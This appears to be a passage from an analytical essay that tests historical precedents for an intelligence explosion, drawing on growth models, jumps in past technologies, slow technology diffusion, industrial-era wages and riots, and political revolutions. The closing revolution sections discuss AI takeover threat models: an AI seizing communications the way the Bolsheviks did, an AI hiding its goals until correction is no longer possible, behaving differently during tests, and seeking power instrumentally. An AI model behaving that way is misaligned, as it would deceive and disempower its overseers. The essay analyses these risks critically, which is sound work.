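For an economy that grows by 1% a year, with B equal to 1, the formula gives 100 years. Each doubling in size also doubles the growth rate, so successive doublings take 50, 25, 12.5 years and so on, which add up to 100.

In Roodman's preferred fit, the median date for infinite output is 2047. In 2019 that date was 28 years away, so with B at 0.55 the formula implies that the world economy should have been growing by roughly 6.5% a year. Its actual growth rate of about 3.7% would put the date near 2069.

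The date also moves as new data arrive. Roodman's median date was 2031 when he stopped his series in 2000, and 19 more years of data delayed it by 16 years. With De Long's figures up to 2000, it was 2022. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2000) gives 2052, give or take ten years. Hanson fitted an accelerating curve for comparison, and it reached infinity in 2004. The best-known date, Friday 13 November 2026, comes from a 1960 fit to world population, which now grows by only about 1% a year.

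None of these researchers expects infinite output. Roodman gives three reasons why the equation must fail before output becomes infinite. It treats investment and invention as continuous and instantaneous, although real projects take time. It assumes that people would keep dividing their income between spending and investment in much the same way even as the economy changed radically. It also ignores the limited flow of energy from the sun and the Earth's interior. When he added natural resources that economic activity could deplete, the simulated economy began to explode and then collapsed to nothing.

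Roodman concludes that the world economy is less stable than the steady growth of the past two centuries suggests. That is reasonable, but it is a much weaker claim than a prediction of when output will become infinite. In his fitted model, the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69. This figure can only be a probability within the model, because the chance that the model is wrong is vastly greater.

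### Smooth curve or separate steps

The researcher Ben Garfinkel reviewed this evidence and doubted that growth had accelerated smoothly. He argued that the figures are too poor to show whether growth was speeding up in the centuries before the Industrial Revolution. He also tested the claim that growth was roughly proportional to output until the twentieth century, and rejected it. Radiocarbon evidence he collected suggests that farming produced separate accelerations in different regions at different times. He found history so varied that he would be surprised if a model with one variable, a few fixed parameters and some random noise could describe it.

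Roodman replied that Garfinkel had rejected only one speed of acceleration, in which the growth rate is proportional to output (B = 1). Growth keeps accelerating for any B above 0, and Roodman's own estimate was 0.55. He added that judging how well a model fits requires stating what kind of errors it allows, which most of this literature, including Garfinkel's critique, had not done. But he accepted that growth may have risen in separate episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that those episodes are over.

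Roodman is right about the logic, but an estimate of B above 0 is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose an economy grows by 0.1% a year for thousands of years, then switches to 3% because of an event that will never happen again. Its growth was low when it was small and high when it was large, so a fit of Roodman's equation would give a B above 0 and predict further acceleration, even though the economy would keep growing by 3%. A positive B confirms that growth was faster when the economy was larger, but not that size caused the change.

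Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, by Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, argues that this dispute matters less than it appears to, because Hanson's jumps also lead to explosive growth within a century or so. Karnofsky concedes that there is no strong reason to expect growth modes to follow a pattern. This is a large concession because forecasters have to identify a new cause of acceleration if growth came in separate steps, whereas on the smooth account the past cause could still be operating. Roodman's and Hanson's forecasts also come from largely the same data, so they are not independent evidence.

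### When the population is made of AI

Growth in the richest countries stopped accelerating more than a century ago, and anyone who bases a forecast on Kremer's theory has to explain why. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, another study for Open Philanthropy, dates the change to about 1880. More output had led to more people until then, but people began to have fewer children as they became richer, which broke the feedback loop. Income per person in the leading economies has since grown steadily at about 2% a year. A commenter on *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman's plain-language account of his model, thought the end of the acceleration needed no special explanation, because models of early growth naturally stop working at some point.

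Davidson thinks AI could restore the loop. If AI systems could do the work of people, including research, more output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas and raise output again. Many standard growth models then predict an explosion, which he defines as world output growing by more than 30% a year. Building computers also takes much less time than raising and educating a person.

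This argument offers a clear mechanism that explains both the long acceleration and its end. Its weak point is the assumption that AI can replace people in nearly everything. If a few necessary tasks still needed human workers, those tasks would limit the whole economy. Nordhaus (2015), in *Information Technology and the Future of Economic Growth*, also treated substitution as the central question, asking how easily information can replace other inputs. His tests suggested that an economic singularity was not near, though he ran them before today's AI systems existed. Davidson lists further objections, including that ideas are getting harder to find and that no part of the economy shows explosive growth yet. He concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation is plausible too.

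His other argument relies on our ignorance of why growth sped up, rather than on a mechanism. Growth in world output first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BC, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Someone who doesn't know why growth rose tenfold twice should not rule out a third time, and 120 years of steady growth are too few to settle whether it will happen. The economists in the largest survey Davidson found were much more confident that growth would stay low. All of them gave at least a 90% chance that growth per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100, but the survey gave them data only for the twentieth century.

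Our ignorance is a good reason not to put the chance of another tenfold rise near zero, but we can't derive a number from it. Two tenfold rises in about 6,900 years average one every 3,450 years, which implies about a 2% chance of another before 2100. But output in De Long's series grew 88-fold between 5000 BC and 1400, 25-fold between 1400 and 1900, and 37-fold between 1900 and 2000. If we measure the intervals by growth in output instead of years, the next rise is roughly due. This is the reference class problem again, and the data don't show which way of counting is right.

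### What the growth record can answer

The record shows that large accelerations are possible. After thousands of years of slow growth, economists in 1700 would naturally have forecast more of the same, and they would have been badly wrong. A forecaster who dismisses explosive growth only because it has no precedent is making the same mistake.

The record is much weaker as a base rate. It contains only two economic transitions, or three if animal brains are counted, and the two are not independent because industry grew out of farming societies. Hanson also identified the transitions by looking for rises in growth. In *IEEE Spectrum* he says that fire, writing and computers did not start new modes, so a forecaster who asked how often a major invention starts a new growth mode would get a low figure.

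Even a correct forecast of output would not be a forecast of an intelligence explosion. The speed-up Hanson describes in IEEE Spectrum needs only cheap machines that can do most mental work as well as people, and he notes that it doesn't depend on how quickly their intelligence rises. AI capability could also rise sharply inside a few companies long before it showed up in world output. The growth record is therefore evidence about whether AI could greatly speed up the economy and, very roughly, by how much, but it is weaker evidence about how quickly AI might improve itself.

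The record of long-run growth does not show who would gain power. Gross world product adds everyone's output together, so the total is the same whether one ruler takes half of it or people share it equally. Growth sped up greatly when people took up farming, yet DeLong points out that they became shorter, sicker and more unequal. In both economic transitions, growth also needed large numbers of people to do the work and have the ideas, so even the most powerful rulers depended on them. In Davidson's loop, AI systems take over both roles, whereas growth depended on people in every period on record.

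## Past technologies: how suddenly they advanced and how slowly they spread

Gross world product combines the effects of thousands of technologies, so it hides both sudden advances and long delays in any one of them. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic is an example of both. Before 1858, news from New York took more than a week to reach London by ship. The cable could carry 98 words in 16 hours, but it failed after about a month, and eight years passed before another one worked.

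People who expect AI to advance abruptly can point to jumps like the one in 1858, and people who expect slow change can point to delays like the eight years that followed. Researchers have collected many more cases of both.

### Measuring a jump

Between 2015 and 2020, the research group AI Impacts looked for sudden advances in the history of technology, with results reported in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020). The group gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a cash bounty and searching Google Images for graphs showing abrupt changes (AI Impacts, *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*). It then looked for historical data on a measure of each technology, such as how much cotton one worker could clean in a day. It finished with 38 trends and left about fifty suggestions unexamined or incomplete.

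The group measured each jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new machine takes it to 800. At the old rate, the extra 200 units would have taken 100 years. Only five years passed, so the machine arrived 95 years early. In general, for a trend that rises in a straight line,

size of jump in years = (new record − old record) / old yearly rate − years elapsed

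For exponential trends, the method counts doublings instead of units. AI Impacts called a jump large if it exceeded 100 years, and robust if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough to make the new figure surprising.

The 38 trends contained 88 jumps of more than ten years. Fourteen of these were large and robust, and they came from ten events. The sizes below come from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015).

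| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
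| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A copper-based superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

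Several famous inventions are missing. Penicillin caused no jump in any of the syphilis figures that AI Impacts checked, partly because earlier drugs already worked, though they were terrible to take. Eli Whitney's cotton gin probably advanced cotton cleaning by 10 to 25 years, but the data are poor.

### Nuclear weapons, a giant ship and the Atlantic

Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would match one kilogram of it. Over about a thousand years, the best rating rose from roughly 0.5 to 2. Fat Man, the bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki, had a rating of about 4,500. On these rounded figures, explosives had doubled in strength every 500 years, and Fat Man added 11 doublings at once, or more than 5,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives about 7,000 years, or more than 3,000 under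 other assumptions about the earlier trend.

Explosive power per dollar made no such jump. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. The same explosive energy from the first atomic bombs cost about $16,800 counting only the expense of building one more bomb, and about $111,000 including the development programme. The comparison is rough, because the TNT price leaves out the rest of the bomb, but nuclear weapons were clearly not thousands of years ahead on this measure.

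AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that some measures improve smoothly because people search hardest for improvements in what they care about most, and there are usually plenty of small ones to find. The survey's results fit this idea. Features of individual products, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for everything else. The three measures that came closest to measuring net value had none, though three is a very small sample and net value was hard to measure.

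AI Impacts doubts that the chain reaction, which makes nuclear weapons an attractive comparison for an intelligence explosion, explains the size of the jump from conventional explosives. It points to the huge gap between the energy in chemical bonds and the energy in atomic nuclei. The bomb also had a budget of about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and by the time physicists realised that it was possible, it was already worth building on a huge scale. An equally large jump in AI would need either an untapped source of capability, as nuclear energy was for explosives, or a feedback loop that turned many small gains into a big one. Nuclear weapons are a precedent only for the untapped source, because the bomb did not help to design its successor.

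The *Great Eastern* shows how much the size of a jump depends on the curve the researcher fits. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's steamship weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the largest British warships had been growing faster than exponentially, on a curve that reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Ship size did not keep following the curve. The *Great Eastern* lost money, its owners never filled its holds, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years. This is a useful comparison for Roodman's curve for world output, which has the same mathematical form, because the date of the predicted singularity in ship size has already passed.

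The transatlantic flight of 1919 has a clearer lesson for AI. Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903, but they could not compete with ships on the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By then they were about four times as fast as the best liners, so the Atlantic speed record rose in one day by an amount that reflected sixteen years of steady progress in aircraft speed. Grace notes that the jump to intercontinental missiles was predictable for a similar reason. A missile that coasts for most of its flight has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean, so anyone who tracked rockets could have seen that their first crossing would break the speed record by a wide margin.

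AI research could have a threshold like this. If AI systems need a person to check every few hours of work, their speed and numbers add little, because the people set the pace. If they become reliable enough to work without checks, years of progress in speed and cost could take effect at once. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, a forum post, gives critical thresholds and recursive self-improvement as the two main reasons to expect a jump. The Atlantic cases show that crossing a threshold can produce a jump. They also suggest that reliability should be tracked directly, since the overall record will look smooth until the threshold is close.

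### How often technologies jump

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump. AI Impacts went looking for jumps and describes its sample as "heavily skewed" towards them, so this figure overestimates the chance that a technology picked at random would have one. AI Impacts treats the 32% as a loose upper bound for similar technologies, because the data for some trends cover only a short period and could miss jumps outside it.

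Even with a perfect sample, the forecast would depend on whether jumps are counted per year or per new data point. On average, each trend had one large, robust jump per thousand years, which implies about a 1% chance in any decade. But 1.4% of new data points were large, robust jumps, so a field that produced ten new data points a year would have about a 13% chance of at least one such jump each year. The difference is very large for AI, where developers publish new results constantly, and the survey's data can't show which way of counting is right.

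Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes it hard to compare slow fields with fast ones. When explosives doubled in strength every 500 years, a century of progress was a gain of about 15%. In a field that doubles every year, it is a gain of about 10^30 times. Jumps of 100 years are therefore common in fields that barely move and nearly impossible in fields that move quickly. Few AI trends will ever show one, so the absence of such jumps is no reason for reassurance.

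For an intelligence explosion, sharp changes in the rate of progress matter more than jumps do. Judging by eye, Grace found at least one such change in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 a change coincided with a jump. The land speed record had been rising by 1.8 miles per hour each year. Soon after the first jet-propelled car, it was rising by 164 miles per hour each year, about 90 times as fast, yet no single record was ten years ahead of the straight line through all the earlier ones. The greatest intensity of artificial light similarly went from growing by about half a percent a year to averaging about 90% a year for 65 years.

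The same selection effect inflates these 15 cases, and Grace warns that the observation needs checking. Still, they show that a technology can speed up many times over and stay fast for decades. Neither of the two AI trends in the survey sped up like this. Chess programs improved smoothly from 1984 to 2018, and AlexNet, a neural network known for its advance in labelling images in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. People did the research behind both, so they are weak evidence about what happens when AI does the research.

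### Electric motors in factories built for steam

Inventors had working light bulbs by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet an observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient, according to a History News Network article on the economic historian Paul David.

David's explanation starts with the layout of steam-powered factories, where one huge engine drove every machine through belts and shafts. Long shafts were impractical, so owners stacked the machines on several floors around the engine, and all the belts ran at the same speed. An owner who replaced the engine with a large electric motor and changed nothing else saved little more than some fuel. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor. The factory could then spread over a single floor, with the machines in the order that the work required,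 and one machine could stop without halting the rest. But this required a new building, new routines and workers with different skills, and abandoning a working steam plant was expensive.

American productivity surged in the 1920s, about forty years after the first generating stations opened. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright connect the surge to the electrification of industry but reject a purely technological explanation, and they compare the American experience with the British one.

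David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, used the history of the dynamo, a machine that generates electricity, to explain why measured productivity was growing so slowly despite a wave of inventions in microelectronics and communications. He thought computers, like dynamos, would raise productivity only after businesses had reorganised around them. Some economists objected that electrification and computing had little in common, but this objection succeeds only if one of the differences removes the need to reorganise.

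### Output and wages in industrial Britain

Britain's Industrial Revolution is the usual test of how quickly new machines affect a whole society. In *Engels' pause*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2009) argues that workers waited a long time to benefit. He combined existing estimates of national output and wages, and found that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while the average real wage rose by only 12%. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. He named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s. In Allen's model, new technology raised the demand for capital, so profits rose first, and wages caught up once investors had put enough of those profits into new equipment.

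Nicholas Crafts, another economic historian, returned to the question in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020) because economists were citing Allen's result as a warning about AI. He kept Allen's preferred wage data but used newer annual estimates of output. He found a smaller gap between output and wages, and no lasting fall in workers' share of national income.

| | Allen (2009) | Crafts |
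|---|---|---|
| Rise in output per worker, 1780–1840 | 46% | 38% |
| Rise in real wages, 1780–1840 | 12% | 18% |
| Workers' share of income in 1800 | 56% | 56% |
| Workers' share of income in 1860 | 44% | 60% |

Most of the disagreement about shares of national income comes from the choice of prices. Allen adjusted wages for the price of what workers bought, such as food, which is right for judging their standard of living. Crafts adjusted wages for the price of what the economy produced, including cotton cloth that was rapidly getting cheaper, which is right for calculating workers' share of income. A weekly wage could buy only slightly more bread than before, yet cost the employer the value of much more cloth. On Crafts's figures, profits rose from 17% of national income in 1770 to 31% in 1860, but most of that gain came out of landlords' share.

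In *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, Allen (2021) still describes the average real wage as flat from 1770 to 1840, with growing inequality between workers. Other historians are more optimistic. Crafts cites estimates that real wages rose by as much as 47% between 1780 and 1840, which is still only about 0.6% a year.

Output also grew slowly. Crafts finds that output per worker had risen by only 16% by 1820, after fifty years of famous inventions. Textiles, metals and machine-making still employed just 13% of workers in 1851, and most farms and services had hardly changed. James Watt patented his steam engine in 1769, but steam added only about 0.02 percentage points to annual growth in output per worker between 1800 and 1830. Early engines burned too much coal to be worth using in most places. Steam's contribution peaked at about 0.4 percentage points a year between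 1850 and 1870, nearly a century after the patent.

These figures are compatible with Hanson's treatment of industry as an abrupt new growth mode, because a century is short compared with the 900 years the economy had previously taken to double. Crafts points out that the population was growing more than twice as fast as the earlier economy could have supported without a fall in wages. He estimates that in the earlier economy this growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter by 1820, but instead they rose 12% from their 1770 level.

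### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830

National averages also hide what happened to particular groups of workers. As power looms spread, handloom weavers' earnings fell from 276 pence a week in 1805 to 75 by 1830. The number of weavers fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850.

Farm labourers reacted more violently to the threshing machine, which separates grain from its husks. Threshing by hand had provided up to half their winter income. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times. Andrew Meikle invented the machine in 1786, but early models were expensive and unreliable, and farmers adopted it widely only after 1810. Between 1830 and 1832, labourers and craftsmen took part in more than 3,000 incidents of arson, machine-breaking and other unrest, known as the Captain Swing riots.

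Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. They searched newspaper advertisements and farming surveys for mentions of the machines and matched these to records of riots in 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6% in parishes without a recorded machine and 26.1% in parishes with one.

Simply comparing parishes with and without machines could mislead, because farmers who feared a riot may have avoided buying them. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Clay parishes had fewer machines and fewer riots in 1830, but they had been no more peaceful than other parishes before the machines spread. If soil affected the riots only through the machines, then the machines caused the difference in riots. By this method,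 each recorded machine led to about 6.4 extra riots.

That number is too large to take literally. With about 600 machines in the data, it would imply about 3,800 riots, more than the roughly 3,000 recorded. The margin of error is wide, and the newspapers missed most machines. Of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked a threshing machine, only 36 had a newspaper advertisement for one. There is strong evidence that machines caused unrest, but weaker evidence of how much they caused.

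The link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong in parishes closer to manufacturing towns, probably because labourers could leave for jobs there. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which poor families kept animals. An earlier working paper, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that patenting and technology adoption then slowed for decades in the areas with riots. The conclusions of the 2020 article do not repeat this claim, so it deserves less weight.

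### Reassurance or warning

Writers on AI draw opposite lessons from the Industrial Revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor cite it as one of several cases in which new technology spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt. According to Crafts, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey sees it as a warning that workers may wait generations to benefit from AI.

The record supports the reassurance that change will be gradual, at least for machines that people had to build, install and operate, but it is much less reassuring about harm. The threshing machine started slowly and still provoked riots more than forty years after its invention. Even when change is gradual in the national average, it can be sudden in a village that depends on a single winter job such as threshing.

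Frey's warning is right about particular trades and regions, but when applied to workers' total share of income, it depends on figures that Crafts has largely corrected. Crafts goes too far when he calls it "misguided" to look to the period for traumatic shocks to the labour market, since he describes the ruin of the handloom weavers himself.

### AI as normal technology

In "AI as Normal Technology," an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case for applying the history of diffusion to AI. They count electricity as a normal technology, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They use the word to describe present AI, to predict its foreseeable future, and to recommend that people treat it as a tool they can keep under control. The prediction is their median outcome, and they attach no probabilities to it.

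They argue that invention, innovation (the step that turns methods into products), adoption and diffusion each have their own speed limit. The economic effect comes only at the end. A model that drafts contracts well in a test has completed only the first stage, invention. A law firm still needs a product that handles confidential files, and then has to decide who checks the drafts and who is liable for mistakes.

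These stages explain how a technology can make centuries of progress at once and still take decades to affect the economy. AI Impacts mostly recorded the best example of a technology on the day it appeared, so the 1858 cable counts as a jump of 2,085 years even though hardly anyone got to use it. David and Crafts measured the effects on whole economies. We therefore can't infer from slow diffusion that invention will be slow, or from jumps that the economy will change quickly.

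One reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI could do much of the work of its own adoption, which would remove part of what made earlier technologies slow to spread. Redesigning a factory around electric motors took engineers, builders and managers, who were scarce and had to learn as they went. Capable AI systems could write the software that connects them to a company's records, redesign its procedures and train its staff, and one company's solution would be easy to copy to another.

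Ending the shortage of skilled people would remove only part of the delay, though. Law, existing equipment, physical construction and conflict over who benefits could still slow adoption. A working steam plant would still be worth something to its owner, and a regulator would still wait for the trial to end before approving a medical device. The Swing rioters understood threshing machines, and smashed them because they had lost their winter income. AI would probably spread faster than electricity did, but nobody can work out how much faster from the history of electricity.

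The AI Futures Project gives a stronger reply to the forecast, which is that the self-improvement loop would run inside companies that already use their own newest models. Narayanan and Kapoor reject a fast takeoff of this kind and consider superintelligence, as usually defined, incoherent. Those claims are about invention, so they need separate evidence, which the slow spread of steam and electricity can't provide.

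History still bears on AI companies because they need enormous sums for chips and power stations, and that money comes from customers or from investors who expect customers. If adoption disappoints for ten years, as electricity's early effect on productivity did, the money could run out before the loop of AI improving AI gets far. This constraint would be weak for a company that already had the chips it needed, but stronger if each step required a bigger data centre.

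AI companies could also repeat the factory owners' mistake. A laboratory that gives its researchers AI assistants but keeps the same meetings, approvals and queues for computing time is like a factory that replaced its steam engine but kept the belts. Its gains would be modest until it reorganised around what the systems can do. But that should take far less than forty years, because a laboratory has strong rivals to keep up with and no brick building to replace.

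## Political revolutions

Power can change hands much faster than a technology spreads. The Russian government lost its capital in about two days in October 1917, while American factories took about forty years to reorganise around electric motors. People who worry about who would be in charge after an intelligence explosion therefore look to revolutions, and they tend to draw four lessons. The first is that a small, organised group can take control of a state. The second is that movements with very different ideals all seek power first. The third is that the people who start a revolution lose control of it. The fourth is that a regime that has looked secure for decades can collapse within weeks.

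The economist James Miller covers much of this material in *Precedents for the Unprecedented*. His examples range from the Praetorian Guard, which murdered a Roman emperor and auctioned his throne, to Soviet factories that met a target for tons of nails by making a few huge, useless ones. Miller says he wrote the catalogue with extensive help from an AI system. Its reference list includes no works by historians, so its historical claims need checking.

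### The Bolsheviks in October 1917

Miller uses the Bolshevik seizure of power to argue that a small, disciplined faction can push aside a larger but divided elite once it controls the places through which orders and news travel. In Petrograd, then the Russian capital, the Bolsheviks worked through the Military Revolutionary Committee. They took over telephone exchanges, bridges, railway stations and government buildings, while their newspapers and speakers presented the takeover as the will of the workers. Rival parties did not agree on a response in time. Miller thinks an AI with a hold on communications and logistics would be in a similar position and far better at propaganda.

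Historians agree that the Bolsheviks seized the telephone exchanges and bridges, but it is misleading to call the party small or disciplined. By October it probably had more than 200,000 members. It had won majorities in the Petrograd and Moscow soviets, the elected councils of workers and soldiers. The Military Revolutionary Committee belonged to the Petrograd soviet, so soldiers who followed its orders were obeying a council they had helped to elect. In *The Bolsheviks Come to Power* (1976), the historian Alexander Rabinowitch argues that the party succeeded in large part because it was open, decentralised and tolerant of argument. Two of Lenin's most senior colleagues opposed the rising, and a newspaper published their objections a week before it began.

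The Bolsheviks had also been involved in an armed rising in the same city in July, which failed and forced Lenin into hiding. In late August General Lavr Kornilov sent troops towards the capital, and the government relied on the soviets and armed workers to stop him. By October few soldiers would fight for the government, and its last defenders at the Winter Palace were mostly officer cadets, with some Cossacks and part of a women's battalion. The Bolsheviks were better prepared than in July, but the soldiers' allegiance had changed more.

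After taking the capital, the Bolsheviks also had to win control of the rest of the country. They won about a quarter of the vote in elections that November. In January 1918 they shut down the elected assembly after one day, and then fought a civil war that lasted years.

The October Revolution of 1917 shows that a party without majority support can take over a state whose army has stopped obeying the government. It is much weaker evidence that controlling communications is enough, because the value of a telephone exchange to revolutionaries depends on the people at the other end acting on what they hear.

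### Weak states and divided elites

Scholars of revolution often give the revolutionaries even less of the credit. In *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), the sociologist Theda Skocpol compared the social revolutions of France, Russia and China. She defined social revolutions as "rapid, basic transformations of a society's state and class structures", a definition that Foran's *The future of revolutions at the fin-de-siècle* calls classic. She concluded that they happened when the state broke down while peasants revolted. Bankruptcy crippled the French monarchy, and defeat in war crippled the Russian one. In her account, organised revolutionaries mattered mostly afterwards, when rival groups fought over what would replace the old state.

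Jack Goldstone, another sociologist, gave elites a larger role in explaining revolutions. In *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World* (1991) he argued that population growth strained states in several ways at once. Governments ran short of money as prices rose, educated and wealthy families competed for too few positions, and ordinary people became poorer and easier to mobilise. He thought a state could usually survive one of these pressures but was in serious danger when they coincided, because a divided elite would not join forces to defend it.

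A small group can still influence the outcome in these conditions. *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) models a vanguard that uses violence to convince the public that hostility to the government is widespread. The model has one equilibrium in which a revolution may follow and another in which it certainly won't. (In an equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour.) The vanguard can therefore fail if people expect everyone else to stay at home.

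Plotters and crowds both played a part in Romania's revolution of December 1989. According to *Streets and Crowds in (Post-) Communist Romania*, some second- and third-rank officials had been plotting against the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu with retired generals and secret-police officers. They took advantage of a spontaneous uprising in the city of Timișoara. The army repressed the protests reluctantly, and only until it realised that the regime was finished.

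This research suggests that studies of AI takeover should focus less on the AI's skill and more on the condition of the institutions that would have to stop it. Divided governments and companies would be easier to push aside than united ones. A superintelligence might also be able to overthrow a healthy state, but revolutions are not evidence of this because most of the states they overthrew were already failing.

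### Hidden discontent

In September 1977 the CIA studied Iran and found the shah's position very secure. Sixteen months later he fled the country. The Soviet Union had supported him until his last few weeks in power. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately told associates in the spring of 1978 that the shah would survive. That December, Khomeini's aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out.

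In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) collected these examples and similar ones from France in 1789 and Russia in February 1917. Drawing on the historians Leonard Schapiro and William Chamberlin, he reports that Lenin, speaking in Switzerland at the start of 1917, did not expect his own generation to see the revolution. Three days before the monarchy ended, the British ambassador reported some disorders, "but nothing serious".

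Kuran thinks everyone was surprised because people who dislike their government hide it while the opposition looks weak. He calls this preference falsification. In his model, each person compares the rewards of belonging to each side with the discomfort of being dishonest, and supports the opposition when

F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

Here S is the share of society that the person expects to support the opposition, weighted by influence, and x is how strongly the person privately favours it, from 0 to 1. F is the social reward for siding with the opposition and f is the reward for siding with the government, and each grows with that side's support. N is the satisfaction of being honest. As S rises, the left side grows and the right side shrinks, which gives many people a point at which they switch. The sociologist Mark Granovetter had already named this point the threshold, defining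 a person's threshold for joining a riot as the proportion of the group that the person would have to see join first (Granovetter 1978).

A version of Kuran's ten-person example shows how much can depend on one person's threshold. Each person counts for 10% of society. The first has a threshold of 0 and protests alone. The next two have thresholds of 20%, so they and everyone else stay at home. Then an official insults the second person, whose threshold falls to 10%, and she joins the first. With 20% now protesting, the third person joins, and 30% is enough for the fourth. The protest keeps growing until everyone has joined except the last person, whose threshold is 100%.

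| Thresholds (%) | Average | Protesters at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 47 | 1 |
| 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 46 | 9 |
| 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 46 | 1 |
| 0, 10, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 47 | 2 |

The second and third rows have the same average threshold but completely different outcomes. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026) likewise says that small changes to the spread of thresholds in Granovetter's model can produce anything from no adoption to full adoption. So even a perfect survey of average discontent would not have predicted the uprising. The secret police would have needed to know every person's threshold, including how people would react to events that had not happened yet.

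Afterwards the uprising looks inevitable. Nine people can now safely say how much they hated the government, and anyone who was content has a reason to pretend otherwise. Historians find many grievances, most of them real, but the same grievances existed in the society where only one person protested. Kuran notes that in a single sentence, written in 1856, Alexis de Tocqueville called the French Revolution inevitable and said that it had taken the world by surprise.

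People may also join a crowd because they learn from it, rather than because it makes them safer. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) describes a model by Ellis and Fender in which poor people decide in turn whether to rebel, after seeing what earlier people did. Once enough people have rebelled, even those whose own information favors not rebelling join in. In that case, a large crowd does not prove that discontent was widespread.

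Models of this kind are hard to test because, as *Coupled catastrophes* (2014) acknowledges, they depend on preferences and identities, which are difficult to compare with real data. Lustick and Miodownik (2019), in *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?*, used computer simulations to test Kuran's idea and examine what makes cascades more or less likely. Simulations can show what the model implies, but not whether real people behave that way. Even in the model, one insult is not always enough. In the last row of the table, the second person's threshold is again 10%, but the third person's is 30%, so the protest stops at two.

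The models also leave out much of the work of organising. The Nation's *History Didn't Bring Down the Berlin Wall—Activists Did* points to the Polish union Solidarity, which led crippling strikes the year before its 1989 election victory. Kuran does include leaders, whom he describes as unusually good at detecting and exposing a regime's weakness. His central claim survives this criticism because the organisers could not see the thresholds either. In *Now out of Never* (1991), he predicts that revolutions will keep surprising the world.

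Revolutions surprise people because people are afraid to say how they feel. An intelligence explosion need not come as a surprise, because the speed of AI research depends on things a company can measure, such as how much its systems shorten a project. The company might keep the results secret, but governments could solve that problem by requiring disclosure.

Hidden discontent is a closer match for the worry that an AI system might hide its goals, behaving well while people can still correct it and stopping when they no longer can. Miller's catalogue compares this to Volkswagen's engine software, which cut emissions only during official tests. In Kuran's model, people have different thresholds for open dissent, so a regime usually sees a few dissidents before it sees a crowd. Copies of one AI model might have almost the same threshold, in which case they would all switch together, with no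 early dissidents. But a developer can test a copy in thousands of staged situations, which the shah could not do with his subjects. These tests are useful as long as the model can't tell them from real use.

### Seizing power first and losing control later

Miller writes that revolutionary movements "almost always" discover that their most urgent task is to grab as much power as possible. His examples are the Jacobins in France, the Bolsheviks, Fidel Castro's revolutionaries in Cuba, the Chinese Communists and the Iranian revolutionaries of 1979. They wanted very different societies, but all took over the army and police, removed rivals, and seized control of newspapers, schools and courts. Miller thinks an AI would do the same, because almost any large goal is easier to achieve with more power. Writers on AI call this instrumental convergence.

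The shared reason is a real mechanism, but his list exaggerates how reliably it works, because a movement that never secured an army or a police force would probably have lost and not be on a list of famous revolutions. The movements that took over from communist governments in 1989 also sought office, yet several gave it up peacefully. For example, parties that came out of Solidarity lost the Polish election of 1993 and left government.

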